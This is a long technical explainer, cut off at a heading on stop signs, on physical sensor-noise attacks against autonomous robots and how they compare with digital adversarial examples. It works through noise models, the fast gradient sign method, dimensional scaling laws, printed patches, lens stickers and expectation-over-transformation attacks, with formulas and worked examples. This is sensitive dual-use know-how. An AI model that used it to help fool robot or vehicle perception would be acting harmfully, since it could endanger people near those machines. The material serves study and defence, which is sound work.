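# Physical sensor-noise attacks on autonomous robots and how they differ from digital adversarial examples

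## Sensors, noise and adversarial examples

A sensor-noise attack physically causes false or degraded readings in a machine's sensors. The attacker directs light, sound, radio waves or a magnetic field at the machine and leaves its software untouched. Such attacks matter for autonomous robots, such as drones, driverless cars and warehouse vehicles, because these machines choose their movements from sensor readings, so a false reading can cause a wrong movement. For example, if a drone's gyroscope registers a rotation that is not happening, the drone will tilt to correct it.

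Machine-learning researchers study a better-known way to make such a robot err, the digital adversarial example, in which an attacker changes individual values in a model's input, usually by small amounts, so that the model gives a wrong output. Both attacks add something unwanted to a reading, but the digital attacker writes it directly into the data, while the physical attacker has to get it through a sensor, which determines much of what ends up in the data.

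### From light to movement

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Yan, Shin and colleagues, 2020) describes the parts that most sensors share. The first is a transducer, which turns a physical signal into an electrical one. When a delivery robot's front camera faces a cardboard box, the signal is the light that the box reflects, and the transducer is a grid of photodiodes, one for each pixel. Photons free electrons in the silicon, the resulting charge lowers the voltage across the photodiode, and the size of the drop measures the amount of light.

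Gilroy (2016), in *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications*, explains that silicon responds to a photon only if the photon's energy exceeds the material's band gap of 1.1 electronvolts, which holds for wavelengths shorter than about 1,100 nanometres. Human vision ends near 700 nanometres, so bare silicon also responds to infrared light that people cannot see. Many cameras therefore have a filter to block it.

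The voltage is weak, so amplifiers boost it, and in many sensors filters remove unneeded frequencies. An analog-to-digital converter then samples it and rounds each sample to one of 2^N levels, where N is the number of bits. The rounding error is at most (V_max − V_min)/2^(N+1), in the notation of *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019). With 10 bits and a range of one volt, the maximum error is about half a millivolt.

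The reading is now a number. A data link carries it to the image signal processor, the hardware and software that turn raw readings into an image. This stage subtracts the value that corresponds to black, fills in the colours that each pixel's colour filter blocked, adjusts the brightness and usually smooths away some noise. A perception model, now usually a neural network, takes the image and returns, for example, a labelled rectangle around the box. The controller converts the rectangle into wheel speeds. As the wheels turn, they move the camera, which changes the next image. Engineers call this closed-loop control. Vision-language-action models merge the perception and control stages, turning camera images and a verbal instruction directly into movements.

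Yan and colleagues write the sensor's part of the chain as a nest of functions:

y = f_m(… f_2(f_1(x_1, n_1), n_2) …, n_m)

Here x_1 is the incoming physical signal, y is the final reading, f_i is the behaviour of stage i, and n_i is the noise that enters at that stage. Each stage receives signal and noise already mixed and typically treats the mixture as valid. Cryptography can protect the data link, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) point out in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that nothing comparable can authenticate the conversion of a physical quantity to a voltage.

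### Noise without an attacker

Sensor noise is the part of a reading that does not come from the quantity the sensor is there to measure. Some of it is always present. For cameras, Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, start from a standard model:

D = I + N_shot + N_read + N_band + N_q

D is the recorded image and I is the clean one. Shot noise, N_shot, arises because photons arrive at random. Their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose spread is the square root of its mean. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. This is partly why dark images look grainy. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) notes that shot noise would affect even a perfect sensor, so a better camera cannot remove the grain entirely. Read noise,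 N_read, comes from the electronics and is usually modelled as an independent random value for each pixel, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Quantisation noise, N_q, is the converter's rounding error.

Banding noise, N_band, is random but identical for every pixel in a row, so it appears as horizontal stripes. Gilroy traced such stripes in car cameras to electrical noise on the power supply. This noise affects a whole row at once because the sensor reads the row's pixels in parallel.

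Other errors hardly vary from one image to the next. Fixed-pattern noise arises because pixels differ slightly from one another. Konnik and Welsh (2014), in *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors*, model unequal responses to light, leakage currents in the dark and offsets. Averaging many frames suppresses shot and read noise but not this pattern. Black-level error is a single offset over the whole image, which appears when the stored value for black no longer matches the sensor's actual black level, for instance after a change of temperature. The offset is tiny, but brightening a dark image a hundredfold turns it into a visible colour cast. Mohammadi and colleagues found that adding such offsets to a denoising network's training data did not fully remove the cast, so they had to train a separate network to estimate the offset and subtract it first.

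Lamp flicker originates in the scene. Many lamps on mains electricity brighten and dim 100 or 120 times a second. Many cameras have a rolling shutter, a design that exposes and reads an image row by row, so different rows catch the lamp at different moments and the picture shows light and dark bands. Little about this is random: the lamp's rhythm and the camera's timing fix the pattern. (What electronics engineers call "flicker noise" is something else, a noise in circuits that is strongest at low frequencies.)

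Gyroscopes, which measure how fast a robot is turning, drift. *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* (2017) separates their error into measurement noise and a slowly changing bias. *Analytic Method for Estimating Aircraft Fix Displacement from Gyroscope's Allan-Deviation Parameters* (2022) also models the reading as the sum of true rotation, noise and drift, with the drift varying over periods from seconds to days. A robot adds up rotation rates to keep track of its heading, so small biases accumulate. An uncorrected bias of 0.1 degrees per second produces a heading error of 6 degrees after a minute. *Towards Learning-Based Gyrocompassing* (2023) reports that, in an hour-long recording from a stationary gyroscope, averaging over longer periods reduced the error up to about 250 seconds, where roughly 0.2 degrees per hour remained. Over longer periods, slow drift dominated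 the error.

### Digital adversarial examples

Nobody selects the values of ordinary noise. In a digital adversarial example an attacker selects all of them. Let x be the input to a model, such as the list of pixel values in an image. The attacker looks for an input

x' = x + δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

for which the model's output is wrong. The symbol ‖δ‖∞, the max norm, denotes the largest change to any single value, so no pixel moves by more than ε. Some researchers limit the square root of the summed squares instead, or the number of pixels that change. In image work the bound generally stands in for a requirement that is hard to write down, that a person should notice nothing odd.

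Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found that examples made for one network often misled another with a different design or different training data. The idea is older. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date early instances of such attacks to 1988 and add that researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against linear spam filters in 2004. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still opens with essentially the same definition.

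*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how an attacker can find δ, starting with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose such a model has four inputs and reports an obstacle whenever the total is above zero. The attacker wants the model to stop reporting the obstacle and may change each input by at most 0.05.

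| Input | Weight | Original value | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.20 | +0.05 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.40 | +0.05 | 0.45 |

The original total is 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.3, which indicates an obstacle. The best attack lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one, each by the full 0.05. The direction of each change depends only on the sign of the weight, so the formula is δ = −ε·sign(w), where ε is 0.05 and w is the list of weights. The new total is 1.10 − 0.75 + 0.45 − 0.90 = −0.1, so the obstacle is no longer detected. No other change within the bound lowers the total further.

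The shift of 0.4 is the product of ε (0.05), the average size of the weights (2) and the number of inputs (4). With 40 inputs and weights of the same average size, the shift would be 4. An image has many thousands of inputs, so an ε far too small to see can produce a large change in the output.

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel. The attacker uses the gradient instead, which gives the direction and rate at which the model's error grows as each input value changes:

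δ = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, where J is the training loss, θ the model's parameters and y the correct answer. It needs one run of backpropagation, which training already uses. For logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, it finds the worst perturbation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise such a model's error on handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%, with ε at a quarter of the full brightness range. For deeper networks the method is an approximation, but evidently a useful one. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, mislabelled a photograph after changes no larger than the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

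Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described that view as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested its premise by computing the linear pieces that make up a network's response along the path between an image and its adversarial version. The path crossed many pieces, and gradient-sign directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did. The four-input example therefore illustrates how the attack works, but it is doubtful as an explanation of why deep networks are vulnerable to it.

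### The same problem through a sensor

An attacker who stands in front of a robot cannot choose δ. The input becomes

x' = S(scene, attacker's signal, environment),

where S is the sensor, including for a camera its image signal processor, and the environment covers everything else that affects the reading, such as daylight, distance, vibration and ordinary noise. The perturbation is whatever difference the attacker's signal makes to the output of S. In the example above, a lamp that brightens all four inputs by 0.05 only brings the total down to 0.2, and the robot still registers the obstacle.

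Yan and colleagues give a version of this formula for signals sent into the sensor, y = f(x_1, n + a'). The injected signal a' adds to the noise n. It differs from the signal the attacker emits, because travelling to the sensor and coupling into its parts both alter the signal. Giechaskiel and colleagues build this restriction into their definition of an attacker, who can choose only the transmitted waveform, up to a maximum strength, and cannot directly influence the true signal, the noise or the circuit's response. They define three grades of injection. An existential injection disturbs the reading by more than noise and rounding would explain. A selective injection makes one intended waveform appear in the output, and a universal injection can do this for any waveform.

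Some security analyses don't model how a physical signal affects a sensor. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), for example, lets the attacker replace a sensed value with any other. That is a reasonable assumption for proving a controller safe in the worst case, but it leaves open whether a real signal could produce those values.

An attacker can produce x' in three ways. One is to change the scene, with a printed patch or a few stickers on a road sign. The sensor still works properly and records what is there, so *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later survey of sensor weaknesses, excludes physical adversarial examples. Yan and colleagues make the same distinction using the example of a hairdryer aimed at a thermometer. The thermometer correctly measures the air around its probe, even though the reading is misleading about the room.

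Attackers can also inject an out-of-band signal, which is either outside the sensor's intended range, such as ultrasound sent into a microphone built for speech, or of a different physical kind, such as sound that shakes a gyroscope. These attacks depend on imperfections in the hardware.

The remaining method is to imitate the in-band signal, the kind the sensor was built to receive. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses, and an attacker can send pulses that pass for reflections. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude this method from their survey because it exploits no flaw in the components; the attacker's pulse reaches the sensor before the true reflection does.

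Researchers do not entirely agree on how to classify attack signals. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen go by the type of signal and its frequency, so they count a dazzling visible light aimed at a camera as in-band. Xiao and colleagues also consider intensity, so they count light that exceeds the sensor's limits as out of range.

### Knowledge and access

The gradient-sign method requires the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs; gray-box attacks fall between the two. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient from repeated queries, often fewer than a thousand, or build a substitute model and attack that, hoping the result also works on the target. Evtimov, Eykholt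 and colleagues (2017), in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, designed stop-sign stickers to fool one object detector and found that they also fooled a second, though less reliably.

Most published attacks are white-box. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on robot vision, of which 20 are white-box. Researchers have good reason to study a fully informed attacker, since a defence that survives one should survive a less informed one, but this makes the list a poor guide to what an attacker without that knowledge could do. An attacker can easily send a thousand queries to an online service, but each query to a moving robot is a physical trial, and often the only response is what the robot does next. A physical attacker also needs to know the sensor, not just the model. According to Xiao and colleagues, most studies assume that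 the attacker has already examined an identical device or read its documentation.

An attacker with a complete copy of a robot's vision model can compute a perfect δ but still needs a way to apply it. To add δ to the image, the attacker must alter the data somewhere between the converter and the model, whether on the cable, in the camera's driver software or in the computer's memory. Li and colleagues describe an attack of this type, HitM, which intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. This access requires tampered hardware or a break-in, and an intruder who has it may find it easier to send commands to the motors. A bystander without it can only change what reaches the lens.

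## Random noise, worst-case noise and the cases between them

Many image classifiers keep working when heavy random noise covers the whole image, yet fail after a far smaller change in the right direction. Both facts follow from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. How much a bystander is limited by being unable to edit the data depends on this difference.

### Direction and distance

An image with d values can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. A classifier divides the space into regions, one for each label, and the surface between two regions is the decision boundary. A perturbation moves the point. In this section, the size of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, unless the text names the max norm.

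A linear model has a flat decision boundary. The shortest path across it from an image at distance D is perpendicular to the boundary, along the weight vector w. Random noise has a random direction, which in a high-dimensional space is nearly always almost parallel to the boundary. If the noise adds an independent amount with standard deviation σ to each of the image's d values, its total length is about σ√d. But the component perpendicular to the boundary has a standard deviation of only σ, however large d is, and the rest moves the image parallel to the boundary.

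Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this to turn an error rate into a distance. The model errs when noise pushes the image more than D toward the boundary. This happens with probability μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, so

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

In their example, pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1, and the model errs on 1% of noisy images. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, and multiplying its size by σ puts the nearest error 0.23 from the original image. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, have 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 from the original. The model classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly, even though the nearest error is at about 1/24 of that distance. If an image had only three values,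 a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error.

Ford and colleagues picture the noisy copies as points on a sphere centred on the original, and the boundary as a plane that cuts off a cap. The error rate is the cap's share of the sphere's surface. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so a plane that cuts off even 1% of the surface has to pass near the centre.

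Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. For each image, they measured the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps instead of one. Most images lay close to the linear prediction, but the prediction can be far off for an individual image. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error with a particular wrong label at a distance of 0.246. A search for that label found an error at 0.189, and a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024.

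They also give a bound that holds for any model. If a model is wrong on a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies, where μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The distance equals this bound when the error boundary is flat and is smaller for any other shape. This bound is arguably the more relevant one for robots because their cameras deliver only noisy images, although real sensor noise is not exactly Gaussian.

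### Perturbations with a few adjustable values

Most physical attackers can neither set every value nor leave everything to chance. They can adjust a few things and use the best setting. Let m be the number of independent values they control, their degrees of freedom. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, study a version of this that they call semi-random noise. Chance picks m patterns, and the attacker may mix them in any proportions. The possible mixtures form an m-dimensional subspace S. If r* is the shortest perturbation that changes the label and r_S is the shortest one within the subspace, then

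‖r_S‖ ≈ √(d/m) · ‖r*‖.

For a linear model, only the component of w inside the subspace helps the attacker. A random m-dimensional subspace captures on average m/d of a vector's squared length, so it captures about √(m/d) of its length. A perturbation confined to the subspace must therefore be about √(d/m) times as large to have the same effect as an unrestricted one.

The table shows this calculation for a 224 by 224 colour image. The last column gives the range that contains the true ratio with at least 90% probability, calculated by applying the bounds of Fawzi and colleagues to a linear model with two classes.

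| Degrees of freedom m | √(d/m) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | 120 to 12,800 |
| 20 | 87 | 60 to 164 |
| 1,505 (1% of d) | 10 | 9.6 to 10.5 |
| 150,528 (all) | 1 | 1 |

Because of the square root, an attacker who loses 99% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as large. The range for m = 1 is very wide because a single random direction may be almost parallel to the boundary.

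For a nonlinear classifier, the law also requires a boundary of low curvature, and the permitted curvature shrinks in proportion to m/d. A perturbation with fewer degrees of freedom has to travel farther to reach the boundary, so the boundary has to stay flat over a longer distance. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes met.

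Their measurements fit the law well. Over 1,000 images for each of four networks, two small and two trained on ImageNet, the average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d. However, these are old networks, and a hundredth of d is still about 1,500 degrees of freedom for an ImageNet photograph. The support for the figure of 87 at m = 20 therefore comes mostly from the theorem, though one sample image did need much fainter noise with m = 10 than with noise in a purely random direction.

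Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, repeated the test on 10,000 ImageNet images with a newer network, ResNet50. They confirmed that the limit on Euclidean length has to grow by the square root of d/m, but found that the max-norm limit, which caps the change to each value, has to grow by d/m itself. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the pixel values therefore needs a max-norm limit 100 times higher, rather than 10 times. One who controls 20 scattered values would need a limit about 7,500 times higher, but an 8-bit image has only 255 steps between black and full brightness. Success rates held up fairly well until the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions.

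### Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness

A model's corruption robustness is its accuracy under noise, blur, fog and similar disturbances. Its adversarial robustness is the share of images that have no error within a given distance. Ford and colleagues' formula relates the two for Gaussian noise, and their training experiments partly support this relationship. Training on noisy images improved both kinds of robustness, and so did adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples.

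The link did not hold for other disturbances. Under the most severe contrast change, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was 55% accurate, against 85% for an ordinary one. Adversarial training and training on noise both reduced accuracy in fog. Another model, trained adversarially on handwritten digits, resisted small perturbations better but was no more robust to noise. Noise tests can also miss a weakness to image compression. Without any attacker involved, an ImageNet model trained on noise fell from 57% accuracy on heavily noisy images to 10% on JPEG-compressed copies of them, which people can hardly tell apart from the uncompressed versions.

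Noise training can work much better than this when data are unlimited. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network on 66 million computer-drawn curves to decide whether each curve crosses itself. The network was 98.75% accurate, but adversarial perturbations of length 0.15 cut this to 12.86%. After training with Gaussian noise of typical length 4.8, accuracy under the same attack was 92.84%. They argue that ordinary adversarial examples lie outside the set of images the model has learned, and that training with noise enlarges this set. The effect was weaker at double the resolution, where accuracy was 88.52% under an attack scaled to keep the change per pixel equal. They don't expect the method to scale indefinitely.

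*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models. It measured adversarial robustness and probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation of limited size. In most cases adversarial training improved both more than methods designed for random perturbations did, with some loss of accuracy on clean images. The methods designed for random perturbations did not make models adversarially robust.

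Robustness to common corruptions can also vary while robustness to attacks stays low. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested image classifiers with an internal bottleneck of adjustable width. As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy under 15 common corruptions fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with accuracy on clean images. Adversarial robustness was low at every width, even the widest. A better camera model or a larger network may therefore improve performance in bad weather without making the system harder to attack.

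Some researchers train models for cases between random and worst-case noise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training that enforces robustness to most perturbations instead of all, on the grounds that worst-case training is too conservative. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, generate adversarial examples but give the most extreme ones less weight, which consistently improved probabilistic robustness. Both methods make sense for random noise, but it is less clear that they suit an attacker who can adjust a few values, because the attacker will look for the rare cases that the training plays down.

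Other studies change the structure of the training noise. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) tests noise whose correlations match the changes that adversarial perturbations cause inside a network, and reports that a classifier retrained on it has a larger margin around its decision boundary. One could also train on noise that resembles a sensor's interference patterns, but no settled theory predicts how well the benefit would carry over from one pattern to another. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) lists explanations of corruption robustness based on a preference for texture over shape, image frequencies and the thickness of the decision boundary. It notes that large evaluations have contradicted several assumptions about such preferences.

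### Two common inferences

Tolerating ordinary noise does not show that a model is safe. That inference assumes that rare errors lie far from the clean input and that an attacker's signal will resemble the test noise. The first assumption is false. In Ford and colleagues' example, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million moves the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.48, still less than a tenth of the distance to a typical noisy image. The second assumption fails whenever the attacker can choose the signal, and the fog and contrast results show that it can fail without an attacker. Noise tests are still worth running because a model that fails them is already unsafe.

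Tiny perturbations fool nearly every network without special defences, but it doesn't follow that sensor noise easily will. Each such perturbation is one particular pattern, and noise very rarely contains enough of it. The perturbation behind the panda error at 0.189 is spread over some 150,000 values and changes each by about 0.0005 on average, an eighth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Random noise would need a standard deviation of 0.189 per value, or 48 levels, to push a linear model across the same boundary even one time in six. Shot noise in a well-lit pixel is only about 1%.

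Ordinary noise does not protect the model either. Noise of 0.01 per value is about 20 times larger than the chosen perturbation at a typical pixel, but it moves the image only about 0.01 toward or away from the boundary, while the chosen perturbation moves it 0.189. In the linear picture, then, the attacker's main difficulty is producing the pattern, because the camera's noise would do little to disrupt it.

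An attacker with a limited set of patterns can make up for their poor fit by making them stronger. By the √(d/m) law, an attacker with 20 random patterns would have to change the brightness by about 11 levels on average to reach the same boundary, and one with 1,505 patterns would have to change it by about one. A person might notice a change of 11 levels, but a lamp can easily produce it. These figures assume that the patterns are random and that the attacker knows the best mixture of them.

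### How far the law applies to real interference

Physics determines the patterns that real interference can produce, so they are not random. Light can brighten a whole image or leave stripes, and vibration can blur it. The effect on the model then depends on how well the available patterns align with its gradient.

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, quantify this with α, the length of the part of the gradient that lies inside the attacker's subspace divided by the length of the whole gradient. For a linear model, the shortest perturbation within the subspace that reaches the decision boundary is 1/α times as long as the shortest one in any direction. A random subspace has α near √(m/d), which recovers the law of Fawzi and colleagues. If the subspace is perpendicular to the gradient, α = 0 and no perturbation within it brings the image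 closer to a flat boundary.

The four-input obstacle detector from the previous section has weights of 2, −3, 1 and −2, and the attacker has to lower its total by 0.3.

| Available change | Change needed per input | Length | Ratio to shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | varies | 0.071 | 1 |
| Lower inputs 1 and 3, raise 2 and 4 equally | 0.0375 | 0.075 | 1.06 |
| Raise all four equally | 0.15 | 0.30 | 4.24 |
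| Raise inputs 1 and 4 equally | none works | – | – |

The last three rows each allow one degree of freedom, so the law predicts a ratio of √(4/1) = 2. The alternating pattern is nearly as effective as full control, uniform brightening needs twice the strength the law predicts, and the last pattern has no effect at any strength. The number of degrees of freedom is therefore not enough to tell whether a given kind of interference is dangerous.

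Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derive a similar correction for random noise whose values are correlated. If Σ is the noise's covariance matrix, scaled so that the total variance is 1, the ratio of random to worst-case size is about

‖w‖ / ‖√Σ w‖.

This equals √d when every value varies independently and equally. It falls toward 1 as the noise concentrates along w, and rises without limit as the noise becomes orthogonal to w.

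The evidence is mixed on whether real patterns fool a network more or less easily than random ones. Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of three words, with d/m about 228. The best mixture changed a network's label while remaining invisible, roughly as the law predicts for random patterns. Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 photographs. The results mostly agreed with the √d rule, but for images with a lot of white the network sometimes tolerated more noise than their upper bound allowed, which they suggest is because white pixels often belong to the background. By contrast, Dohmatob and colleagues point to efficient digital attacks that search only smooth, low-frequency patterns, and to single fixed patterns that fool a network on many images. Both exploit directions that many images' gradients share. Interference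 can also produce smooth patterns, so it may be more effective than a random subspace of the same size, but that has to be measured for each model. An engineer who has the model can estimate α from its gradients on stored images before building any physical test.

The limit on the size of the change also differs. Often nobody is watching a robot's camera feed, so the change need not be invisible, and the attacker is limited by the power of the source, its distance and the brightest value the sensor can record. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, show why a small norm is a poor substitute for these limits. They alter a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with a maximum change of 240 out of 255 levels. The photograph still shows a rose hip after Gaussian noise, motion blur or a saturation change, but the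 fourth change turns it into an image of another class. A strong disturbance can leave the object recognisable, and a model that then misclassifies it has made a real error. If the interference wipes the object out, no model could find it in that image, and the attacker has blinded the robot without exploiting any weakness in its classifier.

The √(d/m) law may also be inaccurate for strong signals, because a perturbation hundreds of times longer than the shortest one may leave the region where the decision boundary is nearly flat, and pixel values stop changing once they reach black or white. Blur replaces each pixel value with a mixture of its neighbours, so the perturbation depends on the scene, and the images that an attacker can produce by varying the blur lie on a curved surface instead of a flat subspace. The law does not apply to that surface, and the practical way to find out whether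 it crosses the decision boundary is to run the model on blurred images.

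## Printed and painted patterns: attacks that change the scene

A printed poster stuck over a road sign can have a different colour at each of many thousands of points, so it can come much closer than a lamp can to the pattern that a gradient calculation produces. However, the attacker does not control how the poster appears in the camera's images, because distance, angle and light change as the robot moves. From 2016 to 2018, researchers disagreed about whether such patterns, known as physical adversarial examples, could still work despite these changes.

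### Where the scene ends and the sensor begins

In the formula x' = S(scene, attacker's signal, environment), a printed pattern changes the scene, an injected signal is the second input, and damage to the camera changes S. If a second, untouched camera next to the first would record the same misleading pattern, the pattern is in the scene.

| Attack | Does the untouched camera record it too? | What the attacker changes |
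|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a stop sign | Yes | The scene |
| Image projected onto a parked car | Yes | The scene |
| Light aimed into one camera's lens | No | The signal reaching the sensor |
| Sticker on the lens | No | The sensor |
| Scratch on the lens cover | No | The sensor |

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) introduced a dotted lens sticker that makes a classifier err without any change to the objects in view. The sticker misleads only the robot that carries it, wherever that robot goes, whereas a sticker on a sign can mislead every robot that passes.

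Researchers classify projected images in different ways. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) groups them with lasers as active optical attacks, because the attacker has to supply light while the camera is recording. But a projector aimed at a parked car also changes the scene, since it puts a picture on the car that the camera records correctly. Rapidly pulsed light is harder to classify because it can fall on the scene and still leave stripes in the image that depend on each camera's shutter timing.

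### Printed images and the problem of distance

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) were the first to test whether adversarial images still work when photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool the Inception v3 classifier, printed them beside the originals, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the classifier on the photos. They measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that stop working after printing and photography. A large fraction still worked, although the attacks did not account for the camera. According to a review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), images made with the one-step gradient-sign method survived especially well. Methods that take many small steps produce finer patterns, which a camera probably loses more easily.

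The phone pointed almost straight at the page, and software used codes printed in the corners to crop and straighten each picture. A robot driving past a sign, by contrast, sees it from many distances and angles.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) therefore varied the distance in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They attacked YOLO, a detector, which has to find each object in a scene and draw a box around it, whereas a classifier only labels the image it receives. They altered photographs of stop signs so that YOLO would miss them, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For an iterative attack, the destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. They concluded that a driverless car would misread such a sign only over a small range of distances and would make the right decision most of the time.

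Camera resolution explains part of this result. Each pixel covers three times as much of the sign's width at 1.5 metres as at 0.5 metres. Stripes that were one pixel wide at the shorter distance are a third of a pixel wide at the longer one, so light and dark stripes mix within each pixel and at most a third of the contrast remains.

The evidence was weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs, which left few images where an attack could show an effect. Coarser patterns, designed against a sign classifier, sometimes worked better from farther away. With the gradient-sign method, their destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres, though this test used only 30 signs.

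### Expectation over transformation

Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could construct a pattern that works from most viewpoints. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did so with a method called expectation over transformation. An ordinary attack looks for a pattern that fools the network in one image, while theirs looks for the pattern that does best on average over many views:

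maximise over x': E_{t∼T} [ log P(y* | t(x')) − λ‖LAB(t(x')) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

Here x is the original surface pattern, or texture, and x' is the altered one. T is a distribution of transformations chosen in advance, such as rotations, distances, lighting changes and camera noise, and t is one transformation drawn from it. P(y* | t(x')) is the probability the network assigns to the wrong label y* for the altered texture under transformation t. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises visible change, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive.

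Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the program estimates it. At each step it draws a few dozen random views, renders the current texture in each and runs the network on the results. For a given view, simple rendering is linear: the image is Mx' + b, where M records which point of the texture lands on which pixel and b is the background. If gᵢ is the gradient for the pixels of view i, then Mᵢᵀgᵢ carries it back to the texture. The program averages these over n views,

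g = (1/n) Σᵢ Mᵢᵀgᵢ,

moves the texture a little in that direction, and draws new views.

Averaging gradients across views removes fine detail. Suppose the gradient in one view consists of light and dark stripes one pixel wide, and in the next view the object has moved sideways by one pixel. When both gradients are mapped back onto the texture, the light stripes from one fall on the dark stripes from the other, and the average is zero. If the stripes are eight pixels wide, the two gradients still agree over seven-eighths of the texture. The search therefore tends to produce coarse patterns. These patterns must also be stronger, because averaging removes many of the directions that an ordinary attack would use, and the previous section showed that fewer directions mean a larger perturbation.

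Athalye and colleagues found that attacks generally required larger changes to work across a wider range of views. A pattern that has to work only under rotations of up to 30 degrees needs a smaller change than one that also has to work under shifts and changes of size. The average colour change per pixel was about 100 times as large in their textures for three-dimensional models as in their flat images, although the two experiments differed in more than the range of views.

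In simulation, the flat images produced the intended wrong label in 96.4% of random views and the three-dimensional models in 83.4%. The team then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and recognised it in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and recognised it in 10. It mislabelled no photographs of unaltered prints of the two objects.

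The printer reproduced colours poorly, so the researchers included random colour errors in T. They expected a more accurate printer to allow smaller changes. The method guarantees nothing for views outside T, and it fails if T is too broad. For example, no pattern can work under a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

### Stop signs on the road

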